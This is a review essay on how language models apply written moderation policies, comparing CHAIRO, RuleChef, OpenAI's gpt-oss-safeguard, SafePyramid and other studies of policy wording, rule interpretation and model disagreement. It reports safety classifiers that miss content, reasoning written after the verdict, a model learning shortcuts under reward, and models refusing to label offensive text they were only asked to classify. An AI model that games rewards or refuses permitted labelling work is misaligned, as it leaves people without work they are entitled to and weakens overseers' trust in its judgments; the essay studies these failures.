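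### Rules written for a single decision

Deep Policy Research uses accuracy only to evaluate finished rules, while *CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026) uses it to train a model to write rules. The model writes a new rule for each post it judges instead of following a fixed policy.

Training starts with posts that already have labels, such as violent, gambling-related or harmless. For each post, a program finds similar ones, and a model learns to explain the label by comparing the post with them. A larger model then writes a general rule that fits the post and its comparisons, and combines the rule, the comparisons and the known label into a chain of reasoning. Mou and Wu discard reasoning that does not match the label and train the first model on the rest. For a new post, the trained model writes a rule, comparable cases, an argument and then a verdict.

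CHAIRO's average F1 on the main test was 89.2 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the same starting model trained on reasoning without rules. Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules without knowing which method had produced each rule. In 85 per cent of cases, they preferred CHAIRO's rules to those a model had written from a single post.

The rules read well one at a time, but the printed example is hardly a rule. The post argues that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination. CHAIRO's rule begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination", which is a verdict on the post, even though the instructions call for general rules that do not refer to particular cases. This casts doubt on Mou and Wu's claim that the rules generalise, which they support by showing that a different model's F1 rose from 74.3 to 88.7 when it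 was given CHAIRO's rules. If many of the rules contain the verdict, that model may have improved only because it was given the answers.

In early experiments, Mou and Wu tried *reinforcement learning*, rewarding the model whenever its final label was correct. This made matters worse, because the model soon learned shortcuts and stopped reasoning properly from rules and comparisons. Rewarding only the label does not train the model to write rules that anyone could understand or reuse. *RLIE* (2025), which describes another method for learning rules from data, warns that such rules can pick up accidental patterns and that people may trust them too much because they come with reasons. If pronoun counts happened to predict the labels in some collection of messages, training for accuracy would favour a rule based on pronouns.

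Readers of a conventional policy can also check its rules against one another. With CHAIRO, a million posts produce a million rules, and nobody can read them all to check for contradictions. The model's wording is also partly random, so the same post could receive a different rule on a second attempt. The trained model writes the comparable cases itself too, so a user who asked to see the precedent might learn that no such post ever existed.

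The rules have very little authority because users could not have read them before posting and nobody at the platform approved them. Any authority they have comes from the people who labelled the training posts. If those people mislabelled a group of posts, CHAIRO will repeat the mistake and generate a fluent justification for it.

A system can learn from examples and still use a fixed set of rules. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write rules as short programs and repair them when they fail on held-out test examples. The model is not used after that, and the finished rules give the same answer every time. People can read and edit the rules before they take effect, so a platform could remove a rule about pronouns before it blocked anyone's message.

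## OpenAI's models that label content under a supplied policy

RuleChef's finished rules run without a language model. Since 2023, OpenAI has favoured a different approach, in which people write a policy in ordinary English and a language model applies it to each piece of content. The model therefore determines what the policy's wording covers.

### The 2023 procedure

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) explains how to prepare a policy for such a model. Policy experts write the text, then pick and label a small number of examples, called the *golden set*. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Wherever the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat the labelling and clarifying until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time to develop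 a policy from months to hours.

The procedure is good at finding ambiguity. Suppose the park's council labels a skateboard as allowed, but GPT-4 labels it as forbidden because it has wheels and carries a person. The council notices that it never specified whether a vehicle needs an engine. A new park attendant could have made the same mistake, so clarifying the rule helps people as well as the model.

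A disagreement can also mean that the model misread a clear rule, or that the expert chose the wrong label. If the experts add a sentence to the policy after every mismatch, they may end up with one that works for GPT-4 on the golden set but poorly elsewhere. If the set has 50 examples and GPT-4 gets ten wrong, ten extra sentences, each settling one example, would bring agreement to 100 per cent, yet GPT-4 might still get one new case in five wrong. A second set of labelled examples that nobody had used to rewrite the policy would reveal the problem, but OpenAI's description doesn't include one.

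The experts also examine only the disagreements, so if they and GPT-4 make the same mistake, the labels match and nobody reviews them. A different model may interpret the clarified text differently, so the company may need to repeat the work whenever it changes models.

OpenAI mentioned an optional last step of training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes of content. The smaller model is an ordinary classifier, so the company would have to retrain it whenever the policy changed.

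### A reader model that anyone can run

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label content under a policy the developer supplies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes the policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its written reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a rule about discussing cheats, or a shopping site one about fake reviews, without collecting training examples.

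The models are a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for matching the judgments of human experts. Developers can write different policies, but the model's training also affects where the boundary falls, because it partly determines how the model interprets a word like "graphic" or "promotes".

OpenAI often launches a product under a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5's biology filter, but had to retrain a classifier to do it. OpenAI's flexibility takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of the company's total computation.

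OpenAI saves computation in areas such as biology and self-harm by first running small, fast classifiers that pick out content on the subject. Safety Reasoner then reviews only what they select. Content that the classifiers miss gets no second check, as is also true of content missed by the word list for filtering training data.

### What counts as correct

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of an internal test in which each model received several policies at once.

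| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 in thinking mode | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger model without the extra training | 32.5% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the golden-set label for every policy, so a model scoring 46.3 per cent could be much more accurate on each policy. If errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 93 per cent of the time on each of ten policies to reach that score, or 86 per cent on each of five. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so outsiders can't convert the score into an error rate for a single policy.

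The report doesn't give the number of test items, so it's hard to tell whether the larger model's 3.1-point lead over GPT-5 could be chance. The golden labels may also favour OpenAI's specialised models, if the labels reflect the same experts' standards as the training did. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot queries, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the larger model, with an F1 score of 81.0 per cent against 79.3. On a public moderation test that OpenAI released in 2022, the larger model led by 82.9 to 79.8. The comparison with the gpt-oss model, which lacked the specialised training, is more convincing. The gain of almost 14 points on the internal test suggests that training can improve a model's ability to apply a policy.

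OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that one may be worth training for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a risk is new or changing, or when a developer has too few examples. A company that already has the labels may therefore get a more accurate boundary by training a classifier, but it can't read or edit that boundary as it could a written policy. The written policy shows where the boundary lies only to the extent that the model follows it.

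### Policies with exceptions

An independent test from June 2026 found that gpt-oss-safeguard does poorly on long policies whose rules affect one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, using several language models to generate and check the material. A model had to name exactly which rules each conversation broke.

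The policies came in three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a policy had about 16 rules that a reader could apply one by one. The second level had about 29 rules, including exceptions that could excuse a violation and conditions that could turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. The third level kept this structure but used made-up concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about privacy or fraud.

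| Share of cases with every rule correct | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When the safeguard model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. It can evidently handle many exceptions when they appear next to the rule they modify, but it can't reliably find them in a long document. A developer could arrange a policy this way, but would have to run the model about 29 times per conversation.

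This scoring is strict for the same reason as OpenAI's, and most platforms only need to know whether to remove something. Errors in the reference labels also lower the scores. If one label in a hundred were wrong, a perfect classifier would match all the labels for a 33-rule policy only about 72 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90 per cent of the model-made labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well people would do. None of this explains the drop from 38.6 to 2.0 per cent, because GPT-5.5 was scored against the same labels and fell much less.

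The errors often involved context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. Models also tended to apply an exception because of a phrase that sounded relevant, ignoring evidence that the exception didn't apply. In the park example, a model making this mistake would allow any driver who mentioned a hospital.

### The same policy in different words

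The boundary a model draws from a written policy should move only when the policy's meaning changes. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested at Spotify whether it also moves when only the presentation changes. Moderators from a large music platform labelled 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. GPT-4o-mini then sorted requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. Palla and colleagues kept the policy's content nearly constant, varied its style, and ran each version five times.

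Labeling was most accurate with a version of the policy that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. In a separate experiment, adding facts and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, so length alone probably does not explain the wordy version's lower accuracy. The effect varied between categories, so a clarification can raise average accuracy while lowering it in one category.

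Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical average accuracy, at 78.90 and 78.97 per cent, but gave different answers to some of the same requests. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when several systems do equally well overall but make different mistakes. Out of 1,000 requests, two versions that are each right 79 per cent of the time could disagree about anywhere from none to 420. A company that compared only the averages would see no reason to prefer either version, but some users' requests would be blocked under one and allowed under the other.

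Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a more careful version of this test on newer models. The models judged records of AI agents' actions rather than users' posts. Three people confirmed that each rewritten policy had the same force, scope and exceptions as the original. Hosted models can give varying answers even when their randomness setting is zero, so Weng and colleagues also reran the original policy unchanged to measure how often verdicts changed anyway. They counted only the changes beyond that rate.

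The most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions from the middle of a rule to a section at the front. This changed 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the background rate, 6.6 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts, and all but one of those changes went in the expected direction. The verdict therefore depends largely on what the policy says, and to a smaller extent on how it is arranged.

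A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, did better. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same text did, but two runs on identical text still disagreed 6.3 per cent of the time. Weng and colleagues classed 31 per cent of this model's changed verdicts as unreasonable, because they concerned clear cases and policies with the same meaning. Since rewording had no measurable effect, these changes were probably random. A user's post could still get the wrong verdict by chance, although a platform could reduce the problem by taking a majority vote over several runs.

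### Rules that contradict a model's training

Platforms sometimes want to allow content that a model has learned to treat as harmful. An esports chat, for example, may tolerate insults that a shop would remove from its reviews. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which more than 20 models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, one each for news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and discussions on a coding platform. Each set listed a few forbidden kinds of content, and the instructions allowed everything else.

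GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules but only 0.51 under the esports rules, so about half of what it flagged in the esports chat was allowed. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to offensive-sounding words instead of following the permissions they were given.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because forbidden content is probably rarer under the esports rules, and that alone lowers precision. The shopping rules forbid all insults, and general insults alone occur in 591 of the 2,000 texts. The esports rules forbid four kinds of content. Three of them occur at most 408 times in total, and the fourth is less common than many others. A model that catches 90 per cent of forbidden texts and wrongly flags 25 per cent of allowed ones would have a precision of 78 per cent if half the texts were forbidden, but 47 per cent if a fifth were. The share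 of permitted insults that each model flagged would be a better measure.

In one example, the rules allowed prejudice based on age. DeepSeek-R1 still flagged a remark about millennials as age prejudice, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that the rules allowed the remark and did not flag it.

The clearest sign that trained judgment can interfere with labelling came from models that Dong and colleagues had to exclude. The larger gpt-oss model, from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, failed to give a usable answer for between 13 and 46 per cent of the texts, depending on the rules. The smaller one failed on about 94 per cent under three of the four sets of rules. The models often returned nothing, apparently because the texts were offensive, although their task was only to label them. The safeguard versions refused 0.5 and 4.0 per cent of cases in the SafePyramid test. That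 test used different material, but OpenAI's extra training seems to have largely solved this problem.

Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 score of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. One of the examples showed a permitted insult. The gain was largest under the coding-platform rules, at 0.07. Examples can apparently help a model apply a permission that it fails to apply when the instructions only state the rule.

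Three of the tested models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, also produced the reference labels, and people decided the cases on which all three disagreed. If two of these models failed to apply a permission in the same way, their error could become the reference label.

### Written reasoning as an audit record

A classifier gives a score, while gpt-oss-safeguard gives an explanation that a developer can read. OpenAI warns against taking these explanations at face value, so they may be less useful for auditing than they appear. It chose not to train the models directly on how their reasoning should read, because it wants the reasoning to help people understand how the models classify content. As a result, the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

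A reader who has the policy at hand can catch this kind of error. In one example from the GMP benchmark, GPT-4o mini flagged an insult and explained that it was "not permitted under the ruleset", although the rules did permit insults. The explanation showed where the model had gone wrong, which a score alone would not have done.

A filter's verdict can also contradict its written reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that identify a harm and then label the content safe, or find content harmless and then block it. Checking for such contradictions is simple enough that a second model could do it for every decision.

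It is hard to tell whether a filter's sensible explanation influenced its verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that when a filter generated its reasoning again several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08 per cent of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), two separately generated chains of reasoning ended in the same verdict for 97.5 per cent of texts. Both papers suggest that the filter reaches its verdict before it writes the justification.

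Stable verdicts alone don't prove this. Two accountants who add up the same column separately should get the same total, but that doesn't mean their adding was for show. The first paper has better evidence from a *probe*, a simple tool that estimates a model's leaning from its internal activity. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

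Neither result is about gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning seems to matter more when the policy is complicated. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a score that credits near misses. More reasoning made little difference when the rules were separate, but it raised the score by 5.5 points when they had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when the concepts were also made up. A written explanation may therefore be more informative for difficult policies than for obvious cases, where the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

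Training can also make a filter's explanations look better than they are. To train their own filter, Wang and colleagues told a larger model the correct verdict, had it write explanations, and kept those that fit both the policy and the verdict. CHAIRO's designers produced its reasoning in a similar way. A filter trained this way will probably contradict itself less, but it has learned from explanations written to justify verdicts that had already been chosen.

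An auditor can test the model's explanation. If it cites rule 7, the auditor can delete that rule and run the model again. If the model still labels the content as forbidden and no other rule covers it, rule 7 was not the real reason. Li and colleagues used such deletions to show that models often ignore the policy they receive, and the same check would work on a single disputed decision.

The auditor also needs to know which policy text the model had when it made a decision. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the policy's wording and format and the reason for it. They acknowledge that recording every small edit is a burden, but their experiment shows that punctuation can matter. Even with a complete log, it may be unclear whether the policy's author, the person who formatted it or the model's developer is responsible for a bad decision. *It is not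 enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that no amount of technical testing gives a community the power to contest such a decision.

### Ready-made policies

Developers using gpt-oss-safeguard had to write their own policies, and many apparently found this difficult. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published six policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as instructions for the model and covering subjects including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on the policies' scope and on edge cases.

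Anyone can read these policies, dispute a sentence in them or publish an improved version, which is impossible with the unpublished constitution behind Fable 5's filters. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them, but a developer who adopts them unchanged relies on OpenAI for both the rules and the model that interprets them. The announcement gives no error rates, so developers who want to know whether a policy blocks a teenager's question about dieting for a school wrestling team will have to test it on examples they have labeled.

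## Five models applying the same 56 rules

A developer who runs OpenAI's policies for teenagers on another company's model keeps the same text but changes the model that interprets it. He et al., who compared AI training with legislatures and courts, measured how much difference the choice of model can make.

They started from a constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for training Claude and turned 56 of its principles into requirements, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive". Some of the rules forbid kinds of content, such as insults or specific medical advice, and others require an attitude, such as caution. They then used five open-weight models to classify chatbot replies in real conversations from WildChat, with a yes or no for whether each reply complied with a single rule. The models were two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma, and Meta's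 Llama 3.3 70B. The team turned off random sampling, so the disagreements come mostly from differences between the models.

### How often the models disagreed

The team measured disagreement with *Shannon entropy*, a quantity from information theory that is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly divided. If *p* is the share of models that gave a particular answer, then, adding up over the answers:

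entropy = Σ p × log₂(1 ÷ p)

With two possible answers, the maximum is 1 bit. Five models can split in three ways.

| Split | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 × log₂(1) | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.2) | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.4) | 0.97 |

When one model disagrees with the other four, the entropy is most of the way to its maximum. The entropy also doesn't depend on which answer won, so four votes for a violation and one against give the same value as one for and four against.

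For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. With five models, this can happen even if each one dissents fairly infrequently. If each independently departed from the usual reading 13 per cent of the time, at least one would do so in half of the conversations.

The models disagreed far more often on two rules, in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The other requires it to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. On the equality rule, the models were unanimous in only 6 per cent of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81. Five coin tosses would also all land the same way about 6 per cent of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83.

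The models' verdicts weren't random, though. Qwen2.5's verdicts hardly changed when the team gave it twelve different instructions for interpreting the equality rule. It consistently reads the rule one way, and some of the other models presumably read it another way. They probably differ because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A model that requires explicit recognition of rights will find a violation in a reply about a spreadsheet formula, while a model that looks for disrespect will not.

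Stronger models also disagree about omissions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 5,000 replies against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Each pair of judges agreed 68 to 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories made the reply inaccurate, while o3 approved it because it contained nothing false. The researchers designed the questions to make values conflict, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

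### Broad readings by default

He and colleagues also tested how a model reads a rule when nobody tells it how. Each model judged the conversations three times, first without guidance. It then had to read the rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of the words and without guessing at their purpose, and finally broadly, by what a reasonable designer would have wanted the rule to achieve. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the team checked which the unguided verdict matched.

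On average, all five models matched the broad reading more often than the narrow one, though to different degrees. For a rule about minimising existential risks and another about supporting life and liberty, the broad reading dominated entirely. But most models leaned towards the narrow reading for two other rules. One bans content that is harmful or offensive to any non-Western cultural tradition, and the other requires a reply to be moral and avoid toxicity, racism and sexism.

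"Broad" here means guided by the rule's purpose, which can shrink a forbidden category as well as enlarge it. In the restaurant that bans dogs, a reader who follows the rule's purpose keeps out the badly behaved monkey but admits the guide dog. The study doesn't report how often the broad reading was the stricter one, so it doesn't show that models forbid too much.

The choice would matter for a policy such as Anthropic's ban on discussing how to produce Schedule 1 chemicals. A model that read the ban narrowly would allow a question about making a poison the treaty doesn't list, while one that read it broadly would block the question because the ban exists to prevent chemical attacks. Anthropic would probably prefer to block it, but then the treaty's list would no longer settle which substances the ban covers. If a policy doesn't state its purpose, the model also has to rely on a guess that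 nobody has approved.

The exceptions are a good reason not to rely on the general tendency. Bans on toxic or offensive content are much more like ordinary moderation policies than a duty to reduce existential risk is. A platform can test its own rules by having a model judge a sample of posts under a narrow instruction and then a broad one. The policy's author should decide the cases where the verdict changes.

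### Telling the models how to read

The team first tried to reduce disagreement without changing the rules. It added to the prompt one of twelve interpretive instructions adapted from theories and principles that American judges use to read statutes. Two were the narrow and broad readings. Another, *negative implication*, means treating whatever a rule's list leaves out as deliberately excluded. *Harmonization* means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict, and *surplus meaning* means assuming that every word adds something. The test used 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement in the panel.

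| Rule | Entropy with no instruction | With the best instruction | With the worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (don't extend to omitted cases) |
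| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (harmonization and broad tied) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Average entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, although some of the decreases were small enough to be due to chance. No instruction was best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with equality and human control, but least with assumptions about the user.

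An instruction can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one of the instructions increased disagreement on unanimous conversations more, on average, than they reduced it on disputed ones. Overall entropy still fell, because the disputed conversations were far more numerous.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to legal interpretation. The prompts with an interpretive instruction also included a remark, absent from the plain prompt, that many rules are ambiguous and that a judge must resolve the ambiguity. One instruction, *consistent usage*, is that a term which appears repeatedly in a rule should keep the same meaning. The rule about human control repeats no important term, so this instruction doesn't apply to it, yet entropy still fell from 0.64 to 0.50. A control prompt with the remark about ambiguity but no interpretive instruction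 would have separated the two effects.

### Rewriting the rules until interpreters agree

The second remedy was to have a small model rewrite each rule. Qwen2.5 then played twelve interpreters, each given a different instruction, and the team measured their disagreement as the entropy of the twelve verdicts. The team applied this remedy to the five rules that divided the simulated interpreters most, which were not the five that had divided the panel.

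The team tried two methods. In the first, the small model saw three disputed conversations and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The program kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the gains became negligible. In the second, the team trained the small model by reinforcement learning. Four-fifths of the reward was for agreement among the interpreters, and one-fifth was for staying close to the original wording.

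These are the rewrites the team selected, with their entropy on 5,000 conversations that it had kept out of the rewriting process:

| Original rule, shortened | Selected rewrite, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
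| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among twelve gives an entropy of 0.41. For the rule about overall threats, disagreement therefore fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in about one of every twelve conversations.

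Seven people judged whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning, and most accepted the selected versions. But the first method failed this check for four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Six of the seven said this significantly changed the meaning, and the seventh was unsure. The rewrite is absurd, but it meets the method's selection criterion because readers of every school can agree on whether a reply contains a song.

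The reward for staying close to the original protects only weakly against such changes because it is based on the number of characters altered, and deleting the word "not" reverses the rule while altering very few characters.

The gains may also not carry over to other models. Qwen2.5's twelve roles agreed almost unanimously on the equality rule, but the five-model panel disagreed on it in 94 per cent of conversations. The team tested the rewritten rules only on Qwen2.5, so the low entropy is weak evidence that five separate models would agree about them.

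### Clearer, or only narrower

A reply that gives a neutral account of the slave trade arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't discourage or oppose slavery, but it satisfies the rewrite because it doesn't promote or condone slavery. Readers agree more about the new rule partly because it requires less. Three of the five selected rewrites similarly replaced a duty with a ban.

Another rewrite of the same rule went in the opposite direction, requiring replies to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture and slavery. All seven people thought it mostly preserved the original meaning, and a majority also accepted the version that only bans promotion. The neutral history breaks the rule that requires condemnation but satisfies the ban on promotion, so a vote on whether a rewrite keeps the general meaning evidently doesn't settle where the boundary should lie.

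Very low entropy can also mean that a rule has stopped distinguishing between replies. If nearly every ordinary reply passes, twelve interpreters will agree nearly every time. The paper gives the entropy of each rule before and after rewriting but not the share of replies that complied, so it can't rule this out.

Suppose the park's council replaces "no vehicles" with "no vehicles with number plates". The new rule is clearer, and attendants will agree about almost everything that arrives at the gate. But it also lets in petrol-driven go-karts, which a council that wanted quiet would have banned. Checking whether the attendants agree can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has asked the council what it wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

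A better test would have the rule's author decide the disputed cases before anyone rewrites the rule. Suppose readers are split on 20 posts and the author wants ten of them blocked. A rewrite under which they all allow the 20 posts would produce perfect agreement but still get ten posts wrong. Comparing the new verdicts with the author's decisions would reveal those errors.

Disagreement still helps identify the cases the author should see. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for flaws in the Model Spec. On the questions where OpenAI's models differed most, all five broke the Spec 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they differed least. Some of these failures came from rules that contradict each other. When a request could serve research or harm, for example, refusing may break the rule about assuming good intentions, while answering may break a safety rule. Changing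 the interpreter can't fix such a contradiction, so the author has to decide which rule takes precedence.

### The same rule alone and among others

The 56-rule study gave its models one rule at a time, but a real policy contains many. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton laboratory, tested whether the surrounding rules change a model's judgments. Six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, judged 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, both one rule at a time and all at once.

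When the models were given the full set of rules instead of a single rule, their verdicts shifted significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot said melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given all 57.

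When models judged two rules together, their verdict contradicted their separate verdicts on those rules in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations. With all 57 rules, this rose to 40 to 80 per cent. Some of the increase comes from the larger number of separate checks. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1 per cent of them, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44 per cent of conversations. The shifts on individual rules show that context has a real effect, but they don't show which verdict is correct.

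Checking one rule at a time greatly improved gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy on policies with exceptions. These results suggest that it can also make a filter stricter than one that reads the whole policy, so a platform that switches methods may move its boundary by accident.

Liao and colleagues also built an automated system for rewriting whole sets of rules. Its two best versions removed contradictions in 18 and 21 per cent of conversations and introduced new ones in 4 per cent. Both versions added explicit priorities and exemptions, which make rules easier to apply consistently, but each exemption also permits something. The team says people should check every rewritten set.

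### Hate speech without a written rule

A platform can also supply no rule and rely on a moderation system's built-in idea of a category. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven such systems on hate speech. Three were specialised services: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints and Google's Perspective API. The other four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), which received a short request that asked them to rate a text for hate speech and say whether it needed flagging, but didn't define hate speech.

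The researchers built each sentence by joining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups and a stock phrase. Many sentences ended with a further phrase, which in the hostile ones could be a call for violence. This produced 958,500 hostile sentences and 378,750 positive or neutral ones. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference in scores between two groups must come from their names.

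On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. The gap between systems depended on the target.

| Target of the same hostile sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.417 (OpenAI's service) | 0.943 (Mistral's service) | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.970 (Mistral's service) | 0.382 |
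| Asians | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.999 (Mistral's service) | 0.372 |

Across all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those about race 0.79, compared with 0.56 for levels of education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Scores also varied more for education and interest groups. Some of these differences could be deliberate, since many policies protect race and sexual orientation but not a person's education or hobbies. The 125 groups also include Nazis and racists, and whether "All racists are evil" is hate speech depends on a policy that the study didn't supply.

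The scores aren't fully comparable either. Some systems' scores measure confidence that a text is hateful, while others measure how hateful it is. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a text it scored at 0.5, but Mistral's would not, so differences in scores don't directly show how much the systems differ in what they block.

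Some differences are too large for this to explain. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the slur, while those from OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral's service and 0.03 with OpenAI's. A platform could settle both questions with a sentence of policy, but without one the answers depend on which supplier it chooses.

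Each general model gave very consistent answers when the researchers tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each. Agreement within each model exceeded 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A platform that tested only its own system would find it reliable and might never learn that another system classifies the same sentences differently. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which system is closest to people's judgment, but the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication reports that the two researchers are now comparing the systems with human perceptions of hate speech.

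### Refusals that change over time

A boundary can also move when a company updates a model already in use. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to detect such changes. It holds fixed copies of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. During the summer of 2025, it prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the pages about every two weeks, and submitted the pages weekly to OpenAI's moderation service. Since the pages stayed the same, any change in refusals came from the AI systems, the team's procedure or chance.

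Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. This was a rise of only about four pages, because each topic has about ten. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse the pages "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", which it had previously repeated. OpenAI had announced neither change. The team points out that the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills were in the news, but it has no evidence that either influenced the company.

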